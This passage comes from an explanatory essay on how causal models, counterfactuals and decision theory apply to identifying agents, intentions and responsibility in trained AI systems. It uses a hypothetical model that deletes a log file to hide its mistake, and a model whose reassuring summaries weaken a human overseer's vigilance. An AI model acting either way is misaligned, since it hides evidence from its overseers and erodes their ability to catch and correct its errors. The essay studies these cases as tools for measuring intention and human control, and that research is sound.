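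Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperation here, but the two theories differ when a correlation does not come from a shared decision procedure. Suppose that falling air pressure brings storms and also makes people more likely to take an aspirin, without their noticing why. Taking an aspirin is then evidence of a storm, which can count against taking one under evidential decision theory but not under functional decision theory, because the weather does not compute anyone's decision. In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure, and both boxes if the predictor relies only on the agent's home town.

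### Supposing the impossible

The main objection to functional decision theory is that there is no agreed account of what an agent using it should suppose. If a program in fact defects on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to cooperate on that input. "If this function had given 'cooperate', both programs would have cooperated" is therefore a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual whose first part could not be true. Lewis's definition makes every such conditional true, including "if this function had given 'cooperate', both programs would have defected", so it gives the program no reason to prefer either output.

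A defender can reply that the program has not yet computed its output, so it can treat both outputs as possible. That is enough to calculate probabilities given each output, but using only those probabilities is evidential decision theory. To distinguish the second program from the storm, functional decision theory needs an account of what would be different if the function's output were different.

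Impossible worlds allow some counterpossibles to be false, but we still need to know which impossible worlds are closest. Suppose the second program is a rewritten version of the first that always gives the same answer by a different method, or a version that differs in one line and gives the same answer on all but a few inputs. It is unclear whether either version would have cooperated if the first program had. In a structural model, we would have to decide whether to draw an arrow from F to the second program, and we can't find out by experiment, because nobody can change a function's output for a particular input.

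## Identifying the agent in a learned system

All the accounts so far start from a list of agents and the options open to each. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, it was already unclear whether to count one agent or two. With a system produced by training, it can be unclear whether there is an agent at all. If there is one, it might be the trained program, the program together with its instructions, or the process that trained it.

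Researchers who used causal models to analyse the safety of machine-learning systems had often just assumed which variables were an agent's decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to identify agents by experiment. Under its proposed criterion, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

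The but-for test is whether the outcome depends on the act, while this criterion is whether the act depends on what it would lead to. Alice meets the criterion if she would not have fired a gun that she knew held only blanks. If Beth was too frightened to move, she would have stood still whatever hitting Alice's arm would have achieved, so her standing still was not a decision in this sense. Fischer and Ravizza's condition that an agent must react to reasons would exclude her for much the same reason.

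### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

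Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
Go left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If we lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It should also go left if we keep the cheese's original probability but make the ice so slippery that the mouse moves in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time.

A smaller change might have no effect. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6, going right succeeds with probability 0.55 and going left with 0.45, so the mouse still goes right. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse did not care where the cheese was.

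### Mechanism variables

An ordinary structural causal model of this case has three variables: D for the direction the mouse chooses, X for where it ends up and U for whether it gets the cheese. D affects X, and X affects U. But the model cannot represent why the mouse follows one rule for choosing D rather than another.

Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second layer, in which each original variable, which they call an object-level variable, gets a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its object-level causes. They mark mechanism variables with a tilde, so X̃ is how slippery the ice is, Ũ is how likely the cheese is to be on the right, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. The result is a *mechanised* structural causal model.

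Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not affect one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, whether high or low. An agent breaks this assumption because its decision rule responds to other mechanisms. In the mouse's case, arrows lead from X̃ and Ũ to D̃.

These arrows appear only if the mouse can find out about a change before it settles on a policy. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese on a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning. The mouse goes right as usual and misses it. This is a *post-policy* intervention on an object-level variable. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the experimenter changes a mechanism on every trial, so the mouse can learn about the change and adjust.

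To find the arrows, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other changes too. The mouse's model has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four variables. Running that many tests is feasible for a simulated mouse but hardly for a real firm.

### Reading off decisions and goals

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To distinguish goals from means, Kenton and colleagues label some arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

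1. Ṽ can still respond to W̃ when we stop W from affecting anything else at the object level.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when we stop V from affecting anything else at the object level.

If an arrow meets the first condition, W matters for its own sake. If it meets the second, V responds to W because of what V can bring about.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the first condition holds. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the location of the cheese, so the second holds too. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first condition. If a coin toss decided whether the mouse got the cheese, regardless of where it was standing, the mouse would no longer care how slippery the ice was.

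The procedure then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. A utility is something an agent values for its own sake. Here D is the decision and U is the utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. They also give cases where it fails. If a robot and the person it assists share a single utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves, the procedure does not identify the first as an agent.

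Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action would bring. The procedure identifies both as agents, because the actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one. A modeller who counted only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward. If the model leaves out the critic, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward.

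The method can also help to distinguish influence that a system is adapted to have from influence that is a side effect. Suppose a website's recommender system can make its users' opinions more extreme, which makes their clicks easier to predict. Some researchers proposed preventing this by training the system on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. But if developers build that model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the policy the system learns. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

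### Frozen policies and prompts

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is frozen once training stops. For example, a program trained on the mouse's task and then frozen keeps going right when the cheese moves, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

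It may seem odd to call a finished training process the agent when only the frozen policy is still acting. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is plausible for a thermostat but less clear for a system that can take in new information after training.

A language model is such a system. It is a program that responds to a piece of text, called the prompt, with more text. Developers usually fix its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, before they release it. Suppose we describe the mouse's situation in a prompt and ask which way to go. If the model answers "right" when the cheese is probably on the right and "left" when it is probably on the left, its answer has adapted even though its weights have not changed.

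Whether a model's policy adapts when the prompt changes depends on what we count as the policy. If the policy maps the whole prompt to a response, a new prompt is only a new observation, and the model fails the adaptation test like any other frozen policy. If we instead treat the prompt as how the model learns what its actions will lead to, and the policy as the rule it follows from then on, changing the prompt can change the policy.

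This second reading fits better with how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because a person who learns that her actions have new consequences will usually act differently, and they add that it is easy to tell her about those consequences in ordinary language. We could also describe a person as a fixed map from everything she has ever experienced to what she does next, but under that description nobody would ever change her policy. If people can pass the test by being told about the new consequences, a language model should be allowed to pass it the same way. Fixed weights alone therefore do not show that a language model is not an agent.

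But a changed answer is not enough for a model to pass, because the model might be repeating whichever direction the prompt mentions next to the word "cheese". To rule this out, we could add to the prompt that the ice always sends the mouse the opposite way. A model that responds to consequences should then answer "left" when the cheese is on the right. We could also add that the mouse's choice will have no effect, and check that the answer no longer follows the cheese.

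A model with fixed weights also cannot adapt to a change that never appears in its prompt. If the cheese moves and nobody updates the prompt, the model will make the same mistake in every new conversation, whereas a mouse would learn from repeated trials. The model can therefore pass the test within one conversation but fail it across many.

### Testing for intention

We may know that a system adapts to the consequences of its actions without knowing which consequences it was aiming at when it acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention with a similar counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends φ if it would not have done the act had the act made no difference to φ. They work out what the agent would have done by assuming that it maximises expected utility.

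In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Suppose an agent pulls the lever. He intended to save the five, because he would have had no reason to pull it if they were going to survive anyway. He did not intend the one person's death, because he would still have pulled the lever to save the five if that person were going to die anyway.

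The rough version fails when someone has two sufficient reasons for an act. Louis plants a bomb that will kill Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed whatever the agent did, would make some alternative at least as good as the act. For Louis, this set contains both deaths, so he intends both. Halpern's 2015 definition of causation similarly treats the two arsonists' matches as parts of a single cause.

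An intended outcome must also be the best of those the agent thought possible, so that failures don't count as intended. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she did not intend the death.

The verdict on what an agent intends can depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a donor chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both schools and clinics. If we also compare it with the other programme, he counts as intending to support only the schools, because he would have switched to that programme if the five schools would have been supported anyway.

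Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem where the side track loops back to the main one, the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. If the collision and the person's death are separate variables, the agent who pulls the lever intends to hit the person but not to kill him. If they are a single variable, the agent intends to kill him.

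An agent can also intend an outcome without making a difference to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of Frankfurt's example in which Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he intended it.

Nobody writes down a trained model's probabilities and utilities, so this definition is hard to apply directly. We can run a rougher test on the model's behaviour. Suppose it deletes a log file that contains evidence of its mistake. We can put it in the same situation but tell it that the evidence will disappear anyway. If it no longer deletes the file, that suggests it had been doing so to hide the mistake. If it still deletes the file, hiding the mistake may still have been one of its reasons, because, like Louis, it might have had a second sufficient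 reason.

### Agency and frames of reference

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings makes it the utility.

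In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They start by assuming that a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that we can judge each of these properties only relative to a prior choice, and the four choices together make up the reference frame.

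For a program that uses a neural network, the agent's boundary might take in the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Kenton and colleagues found that whether the program is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables. Goals are even less constrained, because we can describe any behaviour as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A policy that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of response counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts, and the disagreement over prompts and fixed weights is about which of these changes should count.

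Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument supports, because one of several possible frames may still be better for a given purpose. Once we choose the thermostat's boundary and variables, experiments can show that a broken one does not adapt. An engineer who wants to know whether a released model will respond to new instructions has a good reason to draw the boundary around the model and its prompt. Someone who wants to explain the model's tendencies should include its training.

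### What a capable policy must contain

Behaviour can also reveal what a system has learned about the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. They assume that for every such goal, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query the policy can then work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most:

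√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the mouse has a 0.75 chance of moving the way it chose and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 for sequences of 11 subgoals, 0.065 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001.

The method offers the policy a choice between two incompatible subgoals and records which it pursues. For example, the choice could be between at most 70 successful moves out of 100 and more than 70. A competent policy pursues whichever is more likely, so we can estimate how often moves succeed by varying the threshold. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained policies failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

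They also prove that a policy that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such model. The main theorem applies to environments the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partial observation and randomness, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model of their environment.

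These results do not show that a system uses its information to plan. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. They suggest that, with further assumptions about structure, such a model could support reasoning about intent, and they cite work by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues.

A policy can also meet the theorem's conditions and still fail the adaptation test. It may pursue any goal we give it in one environment but keep behaving the same way when its actions start to have different effects. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. To adapt, a system may need to know which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, which it cannot work out from the transition probabilities alone. "Agent" therefore has a different meaning in each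 paper, and evidence that a model is an agent in one sense does not settle whether it is one in the other.

### Testing language models for goal-directedness

If a language model fails to adapt, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including that of Kenton and colleagues, do not separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal:

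(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

A model's goal-directedness on a task is (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀), where R is its average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. If random choices build a 15 cm tower on average, the model builds a 17 cm tower, and full use of its abilities would build an 18 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it uses them fully.

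To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and simulated how well a model that fully used these abilities would do on the whole task. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, build them despite random disturbances, or do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance.

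Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. In a test, encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to try hard raised its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

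The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not only the tasks. But the models are all old now, and the tests covered only one simulated world. The score also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, taking few measurements could be a sign that it is pursuing that goal instead.

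*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the adaptation test, because its experiments change the agent's environment. The agent's behaviour held up when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. But it was sensitive to cues that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task. A response to such a cue is not goal-directed under Kenton and colleagues' second condition, since nothing the agent could achieve depends on the cue. The experiments also used probes, which are intended to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned about what to do.

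## Assessing what a trained model causes and controls

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide whether to release payments. The model reads a request and notes about the customer and answers "yes", and the bank sends £10,000 to a fraudster. Even if we treat the model as the agent, we cannot yet apply the but-for test, because "if the model had answered otherwise" could mean changing the model's output, its input, its weights or its random seed (the number that fixes the random choices it makes as it writes).

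### Four ways of acting otherwise

The simplest intervention is to change the output. We set the answer to "no", leave everything else alone and check whether the money would have stayed in the bank. This works well if the answer is the last thing the model produces. But many models write out their reasoning first, and what they write next depends on what they have already written. If the reasoning concludes that the request is genuine and we then force a "no", the model has to continue from text it would almost never have written, which may resemble nothing in its training. Whatever it writes next is poor evidence of what it would have written had its own reasoning led to "no".

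We could instead change the input, for example by adding a warning the bank's staff had omitted from the notes. This tests whether the model responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza's account of control requires. If the model would then have refused, the loss depended on the staff's omission as well as on the model's answer.

To assess whether the developers are responsible, we have to ask what the model would have done with different weights. Countless other settings of the weights would have produced a "no", including some that refuse every payment, and nobody has an agreed measure of which is closest to the actual one. Even a small edit can have wide effects. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, edited an old model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, then worked out how the edited model would have continued sentences on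 unrelated subjects, given the same random choices. The editing technique was among the most precise they tried, but the new sentences still differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the changes needed to turn one into the other. The edit was also incomplete. When they applied it to 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 45.4 per cent of the new versions still mentioned Paris.

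Changing the seed leaves the weights and the input unchanged, so it gives an alternative that the model could have produced. Lewis ranks a world with a small, late change as closer to the actual world than one with a different past, so his ranking would also favour changing the seed or the output over changing the weights. But changing the seed can show only that the model might have answered "no" by chance, and does not explain why "yes" was so likely.

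When we use a structural causal model, we have to specify which variable we are changing, but we can't use the model to decide which one to choose. The four changes can lead to four different verdicts on the same loss.

### What probabilities leave open

Suppose that the model answered "yes" without the warning, and that the warning would have lowered its probability of answering "yes" from 0.6 to 0.3. The probability that it would have answered "no" with the warning is 0.7 if we assume that the imagined answer is independent of the random choice behind the actual one, but may differ otherwise.

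The program could draw a number r between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if r is below the required probability. If we keep the same r in both situations, the model answers "yes" in both when r is below 0.3, and the warning changes its answer from "yes" to "no" when r is between 0.3 and 0.6. So half of the yeses given without the warning would have been noes with it. If we draw a fresh number for the imagined situation, 70% of them would have been noes. A different program could answer "yes" without the warning when r is below 0.6, and "yes" with the warning when r is above 0.7. It would produce the right proportion of yeses in each situation, but with the same r, every "yes" given without the warning would have been a "no" with it.

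| How the two answers share randomness | "Yes" in both | "Yes" only without the warning | "Yes" only with the warning | "No" in both | Chance that an actual "yes" would have been a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, same rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fresh number | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Same number, opposite rule | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The chance cannot be lower than 0.5, because the answer can be "yes" in both situations at most 0.3 of the time, which is half of 0.6. It could be anything from 0.5 to 1, and further testing of the model's answers to the two prompts could not narrow the range. The difference in probability, δ, is 0.3 in every row, but a civil court's answer would vary. The court asks whether the warning would more likely than not have prevented the loss, so it would have to answer no in the first row, where the chance is exactly 0.5,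 and yes in the other two.

### Replaying the noise

To get a single answer about what a model would have written if the text before it had been different, we have to specify how the model makes its random choices. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token a probability, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a sampler based on Gumbel-max. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number drawn separately for each token, and outputs the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the network gave it. To get the counterfactual answer, we change the text, let the network calculate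 new probabilities, and add the same random numbers.

Suppose that the random numbers in the bank's case were 0.5 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no":

Without the warning, the values are log 0.6 + 0.5 ≈ −0.01 for "yes" and log 0.4 + 0.2 ≈ −0.72 for "no". With the warning, they are log 0.3 + 0.5 ≈ −0.70 for "yes" and log 0.7 + 0.2 ≈ −0.16 for "no".

The model answered "yes" but would have answered "no" with the warning. With only two tokens, Gumbel-max gives the same overall result as the first row of the table, so half of the actual "yes" answers would have changed to "no".

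The method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the output changes only to a token that has become more likely relative to the actual one. If the new prompt had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7, an actual "yes" would certainly have stayed a "yes".

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random-number generator at each token. Reusing the seed is not enough, because the changed text may have a different number of tokens. If nobody recorded these states, we can use Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure to draw random numbers consistent with the text the model actually wrote. This gives a range of possible counterfactual texts, since many sets of random numbers could have produced the same words.

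In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything she loves. Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, it matched for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love. They then changed one token in each of many answers to 2,000 ordinary questions. Again, the versions regenerated with the original random numbers were closer to the original answers than those regenerated with fresh ones.

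They also had the model invent census records. The men and women in these records had the same median income, but replaying the random numbers indicated that most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women. We could estimate the average effect of sex on income without replay, by drawing many fresh samples for each sex. But claims about what would have happened to particular people depend on the choice of sampler.

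Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to this approach because it treats a nondeterministic system as a deterministic one with hidden inputs and assumes we can change how the sampler works without changing the model. He would use his nondeterministic equations instead. Adding the warning changes the inputs, so either answer is possible, and if we attach the model's own probabilities, the chance of a "no" is 0.7. Beckers allows that the Gumbel method produces a type of counterfactual that is useful for some purposes.

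Another problem is that replaying the noise always favours the token that actually occurred, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. In the bank's case, knowing that the model answered "yes" raises the probability that it would have answered "yes" with the warning from 0.3 to 0.5. This is reasonable if the token means the same thing in both situations. But if the prompt lists "A: pay" and "B: refuse", and we imagine swapping the letters, the method favours the same letter and therefore the opposite decision.

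For some purposes, it is enough that the two texts are similar. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a tool that recovers the noise behind a student's essay, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to produce a similar essay of a different standard. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared noise to compare two models. Neither use requires Gumbel-max to be the true account of what would have happened. A court deciding whether the warning would have saved the bank's money would need a reason to think that Gumbel-max is the true account.

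### Policies that guarantee nothing

Random choice causes a different problem for stit logic, in which an agent sees to it that something happens only if its choice guarantees it. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so if the agent's choice is its policy, the bank's model guarantees almost nothing about what it writes. Even if it refuses an obvious fraud 999,999 times in a million, it does not count as seeing to it that the bank refuses the payment.

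Many operators restrict the sampler to the few most likely tokens. If "no" is then the only token left, the model is certain to refuse, although its weights are the same and its behaviour has hardly changed.

We could instead count each sampled token as the agent's choice. The unrestricted model would then deliberatively see to the refusal by answering "no", because that answer guarantees the refusal and the model could have answered "yes". The restricted model would not, because the refusal was already settled. The two ways of describing the choice therefore lead to opposite verdicts on each model.

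Probabilistic stit logics, which Jan Broersen introduced in 2011, replace the guarantee with a minimum chance of success. An agent sees to φ with a chance of at least c if her choice gives φ a probability of at least c. In Broersen's version, the probabilities are the agent's own estimates of what other agents will do. With a probabilistic stit logic, we can say that the bank's model sees to the refusal with a chance of at least 0.99, which is closer to Kenny's idea of ability.

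However, results no longer combine if we require only a minimum probability of success. Suppose a model meets each of 20 safety requirements with a probability of 0.95, and its failures are independent. It meets all 20 with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so Elgesem's principle of combination fails if the minimum is 0.95 throughout. Somebody also has to choose the minimum without guidance from the logic.

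In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas use a related logic to check what a trained agent ought to do. They base obligations on expected utility. Roughly, an agent ought to see to φ if its best available choices ensure φ. One algorithm checks whether an agent has the obligations its designers want it to have, and another modifies its policy to meet them. They demonstrated both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies. The check needs a complete list of states, actions and probabilities, which nobody has for a language model that can receive any text. Mistakes in the utilities can also produce the wrong obligations, because an agent that gets a high reward for doing harm may, under this definition, be obliged to do it.

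### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose a fraudster sends the same request to 100 copies of the bank's model, and one "yes" is enough to give him access to an account. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, all the copies give the same answer. They then violate stit's independence condition, as the identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma do, and we could again treat them as a single agent.

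If each copy samples its answer separately, every combination of answers is possible, so stit's independence condition holds. But the condition does not depend on how likely each combination is. Even if a phrase in the request made each copy answer "yes" 99 per cent of the time, a stit model of the copies would still satisfy the condition, just as a model of 100 strangers with nothing in common would.

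If all 100 copies answer "yes", they are in the same position as the two arsonists. No single answer passes the but-for test, but each is a cause under the NESS test. Each copy's degree of responsibility is only 1/100. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) implemented a version of the NESS test in a program, partly because most earlier software for ethical reasoning could not handle overdetermination. In their main example, automated agents run two factories beside a lake, and waste from either one is enough to leave a village without drinking water. The program counts both as causes if they start production at the same time, but only the earlier one if it starts a few hours before the other.

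If we divide responsibility among copies, a company could halve each copy's degree of responsibility by running twice as many, which is an odd result. It makes more sense here to ask about what the copies share, such as the weights and the fraudster's phrase. Changing either one would change all the answers together, so the break-in depends on each.

But the copies' individual answers matter more when failures are rare. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of answering "yes". The fraudster's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In about 58 per cent of the cases where he succeeds, exactly one copy let him in, so the break-in depended on that copy's answer. In the rest, at least two copies let him in, so the break-in didn't depend on any individual copy's answer.

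### Influence through later training

A model's outputs can also affect later models, because developers train on text from the web, much of which may come from earlier models. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 1 per cent of documents, half of each new training set is model-written, and each model uses the phrase as often as its training set does. If the first model uses it in 5 per cent of documents, the next three use it in 3, 2 and 1.5 per cent, so the effect fades. But if each model uses the phrase twice as often as its training set does, the next three use it in 6, 7 and 8 per cent. Whether the habit dies out or spreads depends on how the models learn, and no single document makes a noticeable difference.

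Structural models must be acyclic, but we can still represent these loops by giving each round its own variables. The first model's weights affect its outputs, which affect the second training set, which affects the second model's weights. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. If we hold the later training data at its actual values, we find only a document's direct effects. If we let the data change, we have to retrain the later models to learn what would have happened, which is impractical to do for every document when the models are large.

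Predictions can influence what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. A model is stable in their sense if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. A stable model can still be harmful, since the bank's forecast may be accurate only because the higher interest caused the default.

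People may not control a system even if it gives them what they want. A recommender system could satisfy its users by changing their tastes to suit whatever it already shows them. On Lewis's account, a user controls what she sees if it depends on what she wants, and such a system would reverse that dependence.

### Whether people remain in control

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) defines control over a system in causal terms. Their main notion is *shutdown instructability*. It requires, among other things, that the system shut down when its human overseer tells it to, and that the overseer remain vigilant. Roughly, a vigilant overseer would tell the system to shut down whenever carrying on would be harmful. Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all the conditions avoids harming its user.

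A model that always obeys a person's decisions may still not be under that person's control. Suppose an employee has to confirm each payment the bank's model approves, and the model never releases one that she blocks. In a month she confirms 500 payments and blocks none. Perhaps every payment was genuine and she would have caught a fraud, or perhaps she clicks "confirm" without reading. The record is the same in both cases, so we need to model how she would have responded to a fraud.

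The bank could estimate how much her decision depends on whether a payment is fraudulent by adding some fake fraudulent requests. If she blocks 60 of 100 fakes and 2 of every 100 genuine payments, the estimate is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. This estimate may not apply to real frauds if they look different from the fakes, or if she has guessed that she is being tested. The bank's model may also affect her vigilance. If it writes a reassuring summary of each request and she then blocks only 20 of 100 fakes, the model has reduced her control while following every instruction. The bank could detect this by comparing her decisions with and without the summaries, but not by testing the model alone.

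### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Engineers now face some of these problems whenever a team of language-model agents fails. One agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third write code. When the final answer is wrong, someone has to find which agent made the mistake, and at which step. Several research groups have tried to automate this work by giving the log of the failed run to another language model, which acts as a judge.

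The 2025 benchmark Who&When has 184 such logs. In each, annotators marked a *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test plus a rule that picks the earliest step when several pass. Suppose the search agent reports a wrong date and a checking agent fails to notice. Correcting either mistake would have made the answer right, so both pass the but-for test, as Alice and Beth do, but the search agent gets the blame because it acted first. If the code also contained a bug that would have made the answer wrong anyway, correcting only the date or only the bug would not have helped, so there would be no decisive error.

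In the tests published with the benchmark, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

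| Logs | Average length | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated systems | 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Hand-crafted systems | 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

The percentages are consistent with only 63 logs of the first kind and 28 of the second, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures. With 28 long logs, a single log changes a score by 3.6 points. Still, the best of these models were wrong about the step in most of the long logs.

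Zheng and colleagues also examined seven small models whose internal activity they could read. When asked directly, these models found the right step in only 11 to 24 per cent of the shorter logs, even with the best of three ways of asking. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity found it in 37 to 48 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that they do not express in their answers. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, and it may have detected something that merely tends to accompany an error.

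Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this problem in other benchmarks, including *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replay the start of a successful run exactly and then insert an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only cases where the insertion turns success into failure. This applies the but-for test by experiment, whereas annotators who read a log can only estimate what a correction would have done. However, if the rest of the run uses fresh random numbers, some of these failures might have happened without the inserted error. Reusing the original random numbers would reduce this problem.

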